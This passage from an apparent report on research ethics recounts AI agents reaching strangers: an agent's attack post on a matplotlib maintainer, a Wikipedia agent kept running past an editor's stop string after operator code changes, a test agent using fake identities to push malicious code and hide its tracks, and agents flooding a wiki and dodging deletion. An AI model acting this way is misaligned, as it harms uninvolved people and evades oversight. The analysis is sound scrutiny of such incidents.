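| Appeals moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
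| Appeals moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Toxic share of appeals seen | 13.2% | 3.8% |

Moderators granted 90 appeals in all, and the success rates of the two groups did not differ significantly. The form cut the moderators' queue by 70% without an obvious loss to users with a good case, though the experiment could have missed a modest loss because so few appeals succeeded.

Atreja et al. ran their experiment without the users' knowledge, and a review board had waived the requirement for their consent. The moderators believed that users who knew would not behave naturally. Atreja et al. relied on what they call proxy consent, in which someone who knows a group and has full information about the study decides on the group's behalf.

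This approach keeps users' behavior almost entirely realistic. Moderators' behavior is somewhat less realistic, because they knew about the experiment and could see who had filled in the form. The main weakness is that moderators may not be able to speak for people they have banned. They stood to gain from a lighter workload, while the users bore the extra effort. Moderators are much better placed to speak for members when the burden falls on the whole forum, including the moderators.

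### Volunteers, replicas and archives

Researchers can also recruit willing people into communities created for an experiment. For *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, researchers created six new political forums on Reddit and recruited members through Reddit's own advertisements. They randomly assigned people to forums that paid them to participate, emphasised civility, or did neither, and followed the discussions for four weeks. The participants argued with real people on a real platform, but they had all answered an advertisement and had no shared history or reputation to protect.

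*Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that changes Reddit pages only on the screens of consenting participants. It can replace a post and its comments with text the researchers wrote. Participants can vote and reply as usual, but the extension records what they do and sends none of it to Reddit. In a test with 219 people, those who saw altered posts found them about as normal as others found real ones, even when the researchers had warned them that posts might be altered. The test used only two posts from one humour forum, and the researchers chose their margin for "about as normal" after collecting the data.

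With a tool like this, researchers could show volunteers AI-written arguments in what looks like an ordinary Reddit thread, without exposing anyone else. But they would no longer be studying people who have just posted a real opinion and are waiting for strangers to answer. They would still be deceiving the volunteers, who would believe that their votes and comments reach other people. Mao and colleagues had review-board approval and debriefed everyone.

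A replica of a platform gives researchers even more control. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven messages promoting civility on 4,081 people in a simulated news feed. None of the messages significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. It is hard to know whether the messages don't work or people care less about how they behave on a site where nobody they know can see them.

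Researchers can also test a model on archived posts instead of in live discussions, as OpenAI did when it tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview. In such a test, a model can answer an old post, and raters can compare its answer with the ones people wrote. The ratings show which argument sounds stronger to a third party, but not whether it would have changed the original poster's mind. The subreddit's members hadn't individually agreed to OpenAI's use of their posts either, but the test didn't deceive them or take up their time.

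The Zurich team could probably have answered most of its main question with an archive test followed by a study of volunteers. Going undercover was necessary only for learning whether members would notice the AI, which the team never measured properly.

### Posted rules in r/science

Communities often accept experiments most readily when those experiments try to solve a problem the community already has. J. Nathan Matias, who founded Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worked with the moderators of r/science, a large Reddit forum for discussing research, to find out whether displaying the rules would make newcomers behave better or scare them off.

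*A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* describes how Matias randomly selected posts to carry a reminder of the forum's norms and compared the discussions under them with those under other posts. Across 2,190 discussions, the reminder increased newcomers' participation by about 70% and made their comments about 8 percentage points more likely to comply with the norms.

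Newcomers had not agreed to take part, but the message they saw was an accurate statement of the rules from the moderators who enforce them. The moderators could have posted it on every thread without asking anyone. The everyday-testing argument works best in a case like this, because posting the rules and leaving them out were both acceptable, and the people running the forum wanted to know which was better.

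The study also remained quite realistic, since real newcomers joined real discussions. Celadin and colleagues' simulated feed could not have shown whether a message draws new people into a community. The main limitation is the range of questions researchers can study this way. Moderators will help test a welcome message, but they are unlikely to help with an experiment that might make their forum worse or show that they treat members unfairly.

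### The kernel study with a lead maintainer in on it

Wu and Lu could have told one lead maintainer about their plan without telling the reviewers under that person. They could still have measured almost everything they measured in 2020, except whether the lead maintainer would have caught the flaws. The lead maintainer could also have blocked every flawed patch, so the safety of Linux would not have depended on the researchers sending a warning email in time. But the reviewers would still have lost time to a deception they had not agreed to, and the kernel's current guidelines require each developer's agreement.

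A better version would borrow from workplace phishing tests, in which employees may know that fake emails will come but not when:

1. The lead maintainer invites reviewers to join a paid study in which they may receive flawed patches from unfamiliar accounts at some point over the next six months. Anyone can decline or leave.
2. The researchers give the lead a complete list of accounts and patches before sending anything.
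3. They send 30 flawed patches and 30 sound ones of similar length, all addressing real bugs, only to reviewers who have agreed.
4. The lead makes sure that no flawed patch goes any further, and warns any other developer who starts to work on one.
5. The researchers tell each reviewer the truth as soon as they have finished with a patch, supply a correct fix, and publish the full list at the end.

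At 20 minutes a patch, the reviews would take 20 hours, or 80 minutes for each of 15 reviewers. The sound patches would fix real bugs, so not all of that time would be wasted.

The results would also be more informative than the original ones. In 2020, maintainers accepted none of three flawed patches, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 71% for the true acceptance rate. If reviewers accepted 10 of 30, the interval would be about 17% to 53%, or somewhat wider because the same people would review several patches. The researchers could use the sound patches to measure how often reviewers reject good work out of suspicion. They could also learn which kinds of flaw get through and whether automatic tools help.

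Reviewers who knew about the study would probably be more careful than usual. The researchers could estimate how much more careful by using the public mailing list to compare how many questions the same people asked about ordinary patches before and during the study. If forewarned reviewers still let a third of the flaws through, unsuspecting ones would probably miss at least as many, and Wu and Lu's warning would rest on much firmer evidence. If the forewarned reviewers caught everything, the study could not show how they perform on an ordinary day. The study also couldn't show how reviewers who declined to take part would have done, and they might be the busiest, with the least time to look closely at a stranger's patch.

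## Agents sent into public spaces on purpose, 2025 and 2026

Between December 2025 and March 2026, three operators sent AI agents to work among strangers without first asking the strangers or anyone who could speak for them. The agents emailed well-known programmers, proposed code to a charting library and wrote Wikipedia articles. They caused a good deal of anger, even though none of this depended on deception and all three agents told people that they were AIs, one of them only after editors had noticed.

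### AI Village's thank-you emails

Sage, a US nonprofit, started AI Village in April 2025 to see how well AI models handle open-ended tasks in the real world. Each agent has a computer, access to a group chat and a Google account with a working email address. Sage gives the agents a shared goal, runs them for hours a day and publishes transcripts of what they do. The first goal was to raise money for charity, and a later one was to reduce poverty.

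Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, quotes a 21 November blog post in which Sage reported that four Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up information. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so presumably few emails reached anyone. Sage wrote about the mistakes but did not yet tell the agents to stop emailing people.

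On Christmas Day, the agents' goal was "Do random acts of kindness". An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 emailed thanks to famous programmers, including Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text encoding. It got his address from GitHub, where anyone can see the email address attached to a code change by adding ".patch" to the change's URL. It then used Gmail to send him six paragraphs of praise. In the previous half hour it had thanked Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who both created programming languages, and it was considering emailing Linus Torvalds next. Another agent, running on GPT-5.2, thanked the team of the Carpentries, an educational nonprofit, and added that no reply was needed.

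Pike could see at once that an AI had written to him. The sender's name and the signature were both "Claude Opus 4.5", and a notice at the end warned him that his conversations with the system would be public by default. He posted the email on Bluesky and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Most of his anger was about the AI industry, so better wording would hardly have helped. In his view, the industry was wrecking the planet and society while having its machines thank him for striving for simpler software.

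Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* describes Mark V. Shaney, a program that Pike himself had once designed to post in net.singles, a group on the early discussion network Usenet. The program strung together words that had followed one another in a sample text, and many readers thought a person had written the posts. Unlike AI Village's agents, Mark V. Shaney hid that it was a program, but it posted to a public group and didn't look up anyone's private address.

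Other recipients also complained. According to AI Village's own summary, quoted in *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment*, programmers and educators received "hundreds of unsolicited appreciation emails" before people objected that this was spam. Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, was probably right that the emails wasted very little time, since 300 emails at a minute each would take five hours in total to read. The Zurich team had said much the same about its comments on r/changemyview, but in both cases the people affected were angry about something other than lost time.

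Willison objected that Sage had let agents send unsolicited email to real people without any human review, though he did not object to testing models on vague goals. He thought Sage's November post had missed the point by focusing on errors. In his view, only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also disliked the signature, because some people who saw it blamed Anthropic, Claude's developer, which had no part in running the experiment.

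Binksmith replied on Twitter that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so Sage had not yet worked out what to do about it. This is a weak excuse, because Sage had described 300 such emails a month earlier, and Binksmith conceded that it should probably have acted then. Sage then told the agents, in their standing instructions and in separate messages, not to send unsolicited email. It let them keep their accounts because it wants to learn whether agents can run a shop or organise an event, which requires contacting people. The agents later wrote elaborate documentation about kindness that respects consent.

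Willison first thought that disabling the email accounts would have been better than an instruction. He then realised that agents with unrestricted use of a computer could sign up for free email elsewhere, so Sage had to instruct them anyway. But Sage could also have told the agents to leave every email to a stranger as a draft until a person had read it. At half a minute each, reading 300 drafts would have taken two and a half hours, which seems a reasonable amount of time to spend before contacting 300 people.

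Nobody could ban AI Village from email, so the only sanction was public criticism. Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness* called Binksmith's response "breezy", but the response came quickly and changed what the agents did. It helped that the email named the project and that Sage publishes its transcripts. Willison used them to reconstruct, almost minute by minute, how the email to Pike was sent.

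### MJ Rathbun and the matplotlib maintainer

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, describes an incident with an AI agent in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four blog posts. The maintainers were receiving so many poor contributions from people using AI that they had begun to require each contribution to have a human behind it who could show that they understood the change.

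On 10 February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to speed up one operation. According to Longterm Wiki, the agent claimed the change would cut the time from about 21 to 13 millionths of a second. The account identified itself as an agent running on OpenClaw, and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine.

Shambaugh had another reason besides the rule. He explained in his second post that the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners, and that he had spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than he would have needed to fix it himself. He wanted to give a newcomer practice and perhaps win the project a long-term contributor, and an agent that might be gone in a week was no use for that. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the particular machine to be worthwhile, so they would not have merged the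 code from anyone. A reader of his blog replied that a human beginner would have been annoyed to learn this too, and that rejecting the code on its merits would have avoided the quarrel.

Within about eight hours of submitting the code, the agent published a 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh on its own blog and linked to it under the closed request. It had searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him online. The post attributed his decision to insecurity and prejudice, and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent later apologised, but it left the attack online and kept proposing code to other projects.

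The agent, MJ Rathbun, had written "Judge the code, not the coder" under its closed request. The Repairnator researchers gave their bot a human name in 2018 because they wanted developers to judge its code that way. But Repairnator fixed failures that the projects had, whereas MJ Rathbun did an exercise that the maintainers had set aside for people learning to contribute, so they cared who wrote the code even though nobody had deceived them.

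Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply, so that anyone who searched for his name would find his side too. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. His estimate is only an impression, but it suggests that an attack like this can persuade readers who don't check it. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the affair with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had made up. It withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. In his third post, written when nobody yet knew who ran MJ Rathbun, Shambaugh called the site's response an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the site had a reputation to lose.

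### How far a human steered the attack

Shambaugh had publicly asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. The operator did so about six days after the attack, and Shambaugh published their account in his fourth post. The operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did.

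The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, set its own reminders to check for replies, and blog often, so that they could follow its work without receiving messages. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After it told them about the bad reaction to the matplotlib affair, they wrote that it "should act more professional".

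A plain-English file defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. It also told the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information. The agent could edit the file, and the operator said they did not know when the lines about standing firm and championing free speech were added.

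According to The Decoder, they denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and apologised to Shambaugh. Their published statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", though from the context they probably left out a "not".

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. It researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could. The operator's own writing was full of misspellings and looked nothing like those posts.

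This evidence makes it very unlikely that a person wrote the post by hand. It is much weaker evidence on whether the operator asked for the post, because a single short message to the agent could have produced the same public record. Willison (2026), in a note on *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought an OpenClaw agent might do this unprompted, but pointed out that an operator could just as easily have told it to. One of Shambaugh's readers suspected that a person was involved because the attack differed so much in tone from the rest of the agent's blog. Shambaugh's 75% estimate seems reasonable, but it depends partly on the word of someone who is anonymous and has good reason to play down their role. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator has since deleted the virtual machine. Any logs that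 could have settled the question were probably deleted with it.

The operator is largely to blame even if their account is entirely true. They gave a combative agent a blog, discouraged it from asking before it replied to people, and left it running for six days after the attack without explaining why. Shambaugh suspects they were too interested in the outcome to stop it. The operator apparently had no plan for ending the experiment or for telling people they had been part of it.

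Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it stopped posting on GitHub. He also asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. He had found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. The operator seems to have faced no penalty beyond the criticism. Matplotlib already had the rule it needed, but the operator sent the agent there without checking it.

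### TomWikiAssist on Wikipedia

Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial-modelling AI company Covexent, had an agent called Tom that ran on Claude through OpenClaw. He told 404 Media that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought Tom "could probably do a decent job of adding it", as quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned from Wikipedia* (2026). According to ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026), he invited Tom to work on articles it found interesting, watched the first few edits and then stopped checking closely. He had worried that Tom would make mistakes, and found some of its articles quite strange.

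The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of what followed. In the first week of March, the agent began editing as TomWikiAssist, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several articles. The Wikipedian describes its article on the forecasting project Long Bets as a competent summary that would pass a casual review but not an expert's.

Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style of an AI and flagged it on 6 March. The agent soon confirmed they were right. Without being told to, it added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for the accuracy and sources of what it wrote. The notice was honest, but it came only after the editors had recognised the AI. Its promise of responsibility meant little because editors can't hold a program to account, and one of them later asked whom the word "I"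 referred to.

Wikipedia already prohibited articles written from scratch by AI, and the agent, TomWikiAssist, had not applied for the approval that bots need. Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account. *The Interrogation*, a blog post published under the agent's name, called the block "Fair".

Most of the trouble came afterwards. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked what the agent was for on the account's talk page, where blocked users can normally still write. The agent answered at length and gave its operator's full name unprompted. Lebleu then asked whether Jacobs had told it to edit Wikipedia. It replied that he had set a general direction, but that it had chosen the articles itself and he had not reviewed the edits before they went live. If Jacobs did watch the first few edits, he must have done so after they were public.

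Another editor twice posted a string of characters that triggers safety features in Claude models, to try to stop the agent. According to The Wikipedian, the agent stopped the first time, before the block, but continued the second time. The editor then found evidence on GitHub that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts. If the change was meant to defeat the string, the operator knew that editors wanted the agent to stop and made it harder for them to stop it.

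The agent then posted a complaint about this editor on its own talk page. It objected to the word "clanker", an insult for robots, described the string as harassment, and called the questions about its operator an attack on a private person. Because the block prevented it from filing a formal complaint, it asked uninvolved editors to file one. Wikipedia's administrators then revoked its access to the talk page too.

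The agent kept posting on its blog and on Moltbook, the social network for agents, and news sites wrote about an AI's fury at its ban. The headline of 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* mentioned "angry blogs", although the agent's post *The Interrogation* is fairly mild. Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so the posts are poor evidence of how an agent acts on its own when people turn it away.

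### An overreaction?

Jacobs objected less to the block than to the string and the attempts to identify him, and he called the response an overreaction. "I was surprised how upset some people got," he said in an interview listed in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026). His complaint was partly justified. Wikipedia strictly forbids its editors to reveal one another's identities, yet an editor asked the agent for Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts and emailed the account to ask whether Bryan was there. The editors had good reason to look for someone who could stop the agent, but they didn't need to know his employment history to do that.

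The agent caused disruption even if its articles did little damage. Volunteers had to check its work, decide which rules applied, answer its complaint and consider whether it had broken the privacy rule by naming its own operator. Jacobs could have spared them this unpaid work by asking beforehand, and he would probably have received a quick refusal.

### The new guideline

On 20 March, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them to suggest improvements to their own writing and to help with translation. The earlier rule covered only articles written from scratch (Semafor, *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles*, 2026), so it was less clear whether an agent was allowed to expand existing ones.

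TomWikiAssist probably helped bring about the change, but Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, which puts the vote at 40 to 2, says the agent was not the reason for it. The change came exactly two weeks after volunteers flagged the agent, but editors had been discussing how to protect the site from AI agents since mid-February, in a thread that drew more than 140 comments. An editor quoted by ForkLog said that earlier proposals had failed or been weakened. According to *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), Lebleu proposed the guideline with help from a volunteer group that cleans up AI-written text. In Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Lebleu explained that it was meant for agents as well as people, since an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

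Lebleu also thought Wikipedia had been lucky that this agent was open about being an AI, because others have a reason to hide it. On 19 March, editors had reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was making AI-written edits across many articles through home internet connections and ignoring warnings. They blocked it, and it stopped without arguing. An operator comparing the two accounts might well conclude that disclosing an AI only brings more questions.

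### Why saying "I am an AI" was not enough

The agents in these three cases were labeled as AI, either from the start or soon afterward, but the objections hardly changed. Labels would have been an obvious remedy after r/changemyview, where members objected above all to machines posing as people. Pike knew that an AI was thanking him. Shambaugh closed the request because an AI had made it, and Wikipedia's editors blocked an account that had just told them it was an AI.

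The labels did some good. Shambaugh wrote that because he knew his attacker was an AI, he didn't have to fear an obsessive human coming after him in person. Wikipedia's editors could ask the agent direct questions and get usable answers. But people see a label only after the agent has reached them. By the time Pike read the notice at the bottom of the email, the agent had already found his address and written to him.

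None of the three operators had a person decide whether a particular stranger should be contacted. Sage chose a goal and let the agents choose the recipients, so nobody there could say why Rob Pike should be thanked. MJ Rathbun's operator told it to respond without asking, and Jacobs stopped checking. The earlier covert experiments had more supervision. Wu and Lu picked their own bugs and wrote to the maintainers themselves, and a Zurich researcher read every comment before it appeared. Their judgment was poor, but a person had exercised it and could be asked why a survivor's invented story had seemed acceptable.

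How the agents responded to refusals also mattered a great deal. An unwanted email or a small code change takes a minute or two to deal with, but as in the Linux affair, the larger burden can come later. Sage told its agents to stop when recipients complained, and the affair was over within days. The other two agents responded to a refusal by writing about the people who had refused them, which took up far more of those people's time than the original contribution. Willison accordingly judged the matplotlib affair "significantly worse" than AI Village's emails, although the operator of MJ Rathbun had at least set out to produce something useful.

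Stopping an agent also requires someone who will take responsibility for it. The email Pike received gave the name and web address of a project, and the project's co-creator replied publicly and changed the instructions. Shambaugh had to appeal to an unknown operator and wait while the agent kept sending code to other maintainers. TomWikiAssist readily gave Jacobs's name, but when an editor emailed the account to ask whether he was there, the agent read the message and didn't reply.

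## Agents under test that reached strangers, 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in tests or training reached people nobody had meant them to contact. One agent pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, a large group filled a small German-language wiki with notes to one another, and another agent sent a false murder tip to a police website. Agents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests also broke into company systems, but companies usually have staff to deal with a break-in, while the wiki had only one moderator working in the evenings.

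Nobody had approved the agents' contact with strangers, because nobody had planned it. Wu and Lu and the Zurich team knew whom they had deceived and could have told them at any time, but the operators of these agents couldn't tell anyone until they found out that the contact had happened.

### A pull request and its invented supporters

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an agent has to find, for example, a protected piece of data. The institute ran seven models 122 times in all. It gave them open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure everything the models could do.

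In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

The main target of one agent under test was the maintainer of an open-source project on GitHub. The agent researched the project's maintainers, then proposed a malicious code change from one account and used others to urge the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the pull request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

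The agent also sent messages and files directly to people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code only inside an isolated environment. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

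The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being careful. The maintainer, who did not know about the test, was the last safeguard between the agent's code and the project's users.

### Three days unnoticed, and a report within a week

The unwanted actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found the malicious pull request and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself. Such monitoring might have caught the agent creating its first false identity.

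The institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with, and it contacted other people affected. It published its report on Tuesday 4 August, the same day as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. Its public account contains no apology to the maintainer, though the institute may have apologised privately.

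That account is frank about the institute's own role. In several runs, staff had set up the task incorrectly, so it seemed to have no permitted solution. Those errors can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The institute had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

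Experts interviewed by Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again* disagreed about how seriously to take the agents' behaviour. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," said Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who worried that talk of AI going rogue hides the human decisions behind such incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety group Apollo Research, considered the experiment reasonable but the behaviour very serious, because it keeps appearing in models from companies with strong financial reasons to prevent it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, criticised the institute more bluntly: "You just don't test without monitoring." Martin's point matters most for the maintainer, because someone monitoring the agent could have stopped it, whatever caused its behaviour.

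### Why the agent went on

During the test, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether that mistake explains the attack. They recreated the moment just before the agent submitted its code, using a simulator to supply the replies so that no real person was involved. Then they edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

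After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. After they added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

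Mythos 5 often had poor reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. It is unreasonable to expect maintainers to prove to a stranger's software that they exist, especially by giving up ordinary tools.

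These experiments replay only one incident, in a simulation. They also put the prohibition in a summary, whereas operators would normally put it in the agent's instructions, where it might work better. Still, it is hard to blame the original attack on missing information alone, since the model continued even when it had that information.

Järviniemi and colleagues published this work on 23 October after comparing findings with Anthropic, which released its own analysis of the incident. Anthropic had promised that analysis in an earlier post about four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. The institute was also giving transcripts to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review. In its study of an earlier incident, Anthropic had noted that its own after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made the actions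 look justified.

### Compared with the kernel patches of 2020

The attack resembles the University of Minnesota's experiment closely enough to compare them directly.

| | Linux kernel, 2020 | Institute's test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the study | Whether reviewers miss planted flaws | What AI models can do on a simulated network |
| Who chose the project and people | Two researchers | The agent |
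| False identities | Two accounts that hid the researchers' names | Several invented people supporting the code |
| Plan if a reviewer approved the code | Warn the reviewer at once and supply a correct fix | None |
| Harmful code accepted | None | None |
| Details reached those affected | After about eight months | Within ten days |

The 2026 maintainer was treated worse than the kernel reviewers in almost every aspect of the contact itself. They dealt with an unknown contributor, while the maintainer had to resist what looked like several people who agreed with one another. Wu and Lu also had a way to stop. If the maintainer had approved the agent's code soon after it arrived, the code could have been in the project for hours or days before the institute noticed.

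An ethics board would have had even less reason to review the institute's plan than Wu and Lu's study. Wu and Lu recorded how maintainers reacted, whereas the institute was measuring models and did not intend to learn anything about maintainers. The maintainers would therefore not have been subjects under a definition like the Common Rule's. *The Menlo Report*'s question, whether the work could harm humans, fits much better, and anyone who asked it about an agent with hacking skills and open internet access should have considered harm to strangers.

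The institute handled the aftermath far better than Wu and Lu, who had withheld the details of their patches and so made the long recheck of the university's commits necessary. The institute reviewed all 122 runs, listed the actions it found and had GitHub remove what remained. Maintainers have much less to recheck when they know which accounts were false and which code was malicious.

### Six weeks of evenings on DseWiki

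DseWiki is a German-language wiki for software developers that had been open to anyone since 2001. It belongs to Helmut Leitner of Graz, Austria, although news reports placed it in Germany, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*. It had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

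The OpenAI agents that arrived in May were answering timed research questions, for instance about wages in US census data. They were only supposed to read the web but found they could also write to some old wikis. Later groups of agents got the same questions, so an answer left on a wiki could save them work, but the posts were of no use to the wiki's readers.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the agents' first posts on DseWiki to 24 May. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. Starting on 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They replaced the wiki's front page with lists of links nine times, and it had to be restored each time.

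By 19 June the agents had detected that pages were being deleted in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". For the next five days, according to Business Today, some 400 new pages appeared daily and the moderator removed about 100. At those rates the backlog grew by about 1,500 pages, though it may have been somewhat less because the edits stopped on 22 June.

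The clean-up went on for another five weeks. Clearing 1,500 pages at 100 a day would have taken only 15 more evenings, but the agents had also created many pages earlier. Cornelißen puts the agents' total at about 4,584 pages, compared with 2,640 that people had written in 25 years. Deleting the agents' pages at 100 a day would take 46 days, which is close to the six weeks of evenings that Business Today reports. At half a minute a page, it would take 38 hours, which fits the reported "tens of hours".

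Counts of the posts vary mostly because they measure different things. The figure of about 18,000 covers posts on six wikis between 11 May and 2 July. Reuters reports more than 15,000 on DseWiki alone, while the dataset that others can check contains 13,403 posts from that wiki.

About half of the accounts had names that suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The names were little help to the moderator, because any spammer can choose such a name and none of the posts named anyone who could stop them. The email AI Village's agent sent to Rob Pike at least named a project whose staff would answer.

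On 4 September, Leitner posted a notice that anyone who wanted to edit DseWiki would now need a password from him. The wiki had stayed open through 25 years of ordinary spam, until a test unrelated to it led him to restrict editing. It may lose few contributors, since it had only two edits a year.

### What OpenAI knew and when

Four people outside OpenAI, including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, uncovered all this while searching the internet in late August for traces of unauthorised agents. They published their findings on 4 September. The same day, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet. Their sources also said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation of such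 behaviour.

OpenAI first replied that it couldn't respond meaningfully to a report it had not been allowed to see. It denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The denial left open whether anyone else had done so and how long the company had known.

The wiki's visitor records suggest that someone at OpenAI knew well before late August. According to SiliconANGLE, visits from the company's network in San Francisco first appeared on 21 June and resembled a person browsing the site. The agents stopped the next day. The researchers infer that employees found the activity and shut it down, which seems the most likely explanation. This doesn't contradict the Reuters sources, because an engineer could have stopped a faulty run in June without senior officials hearing of it until August.

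On 5 September OpenAI confirmed what it called the "wiki incident" and acknowledged that it had not disclosed it publicly. It said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, as a research matter to describe in technical publications, as it had already done with similar behaviour in its internal coding agents. OpenAI had instead handled the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face through a security process and disclosed it the next day. The company promised a framework for reporting misalignment and said it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways.

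This explanation is believable, and Willison saw no sense in a deliberate cover-up when the evidence was on public websites. But it doesn't excuse OpenAI's failure to contact the wiki. Leitner can't work out who filled his site with thousands of pages, or whether they will be back, from a general description of misbehaving agents in a technical document. OpenAI could have emailed him without first deciding how to classify the incident.

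Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the episode. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but it would not say when.

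An earlier report to the EU might not have helped the moderator either. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that reports under the EU's code of practice for AI go to authorities, not the public, and that a dormant wiki full of agent posts fits none of the code's categories cleanly. The article says the gap covers incidents without measurable harm. The harm here is fairly easy to measure, since someone spent tens of hours deleting pages, but it was small and affected one person.

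### A chemistry class and Wikimedia

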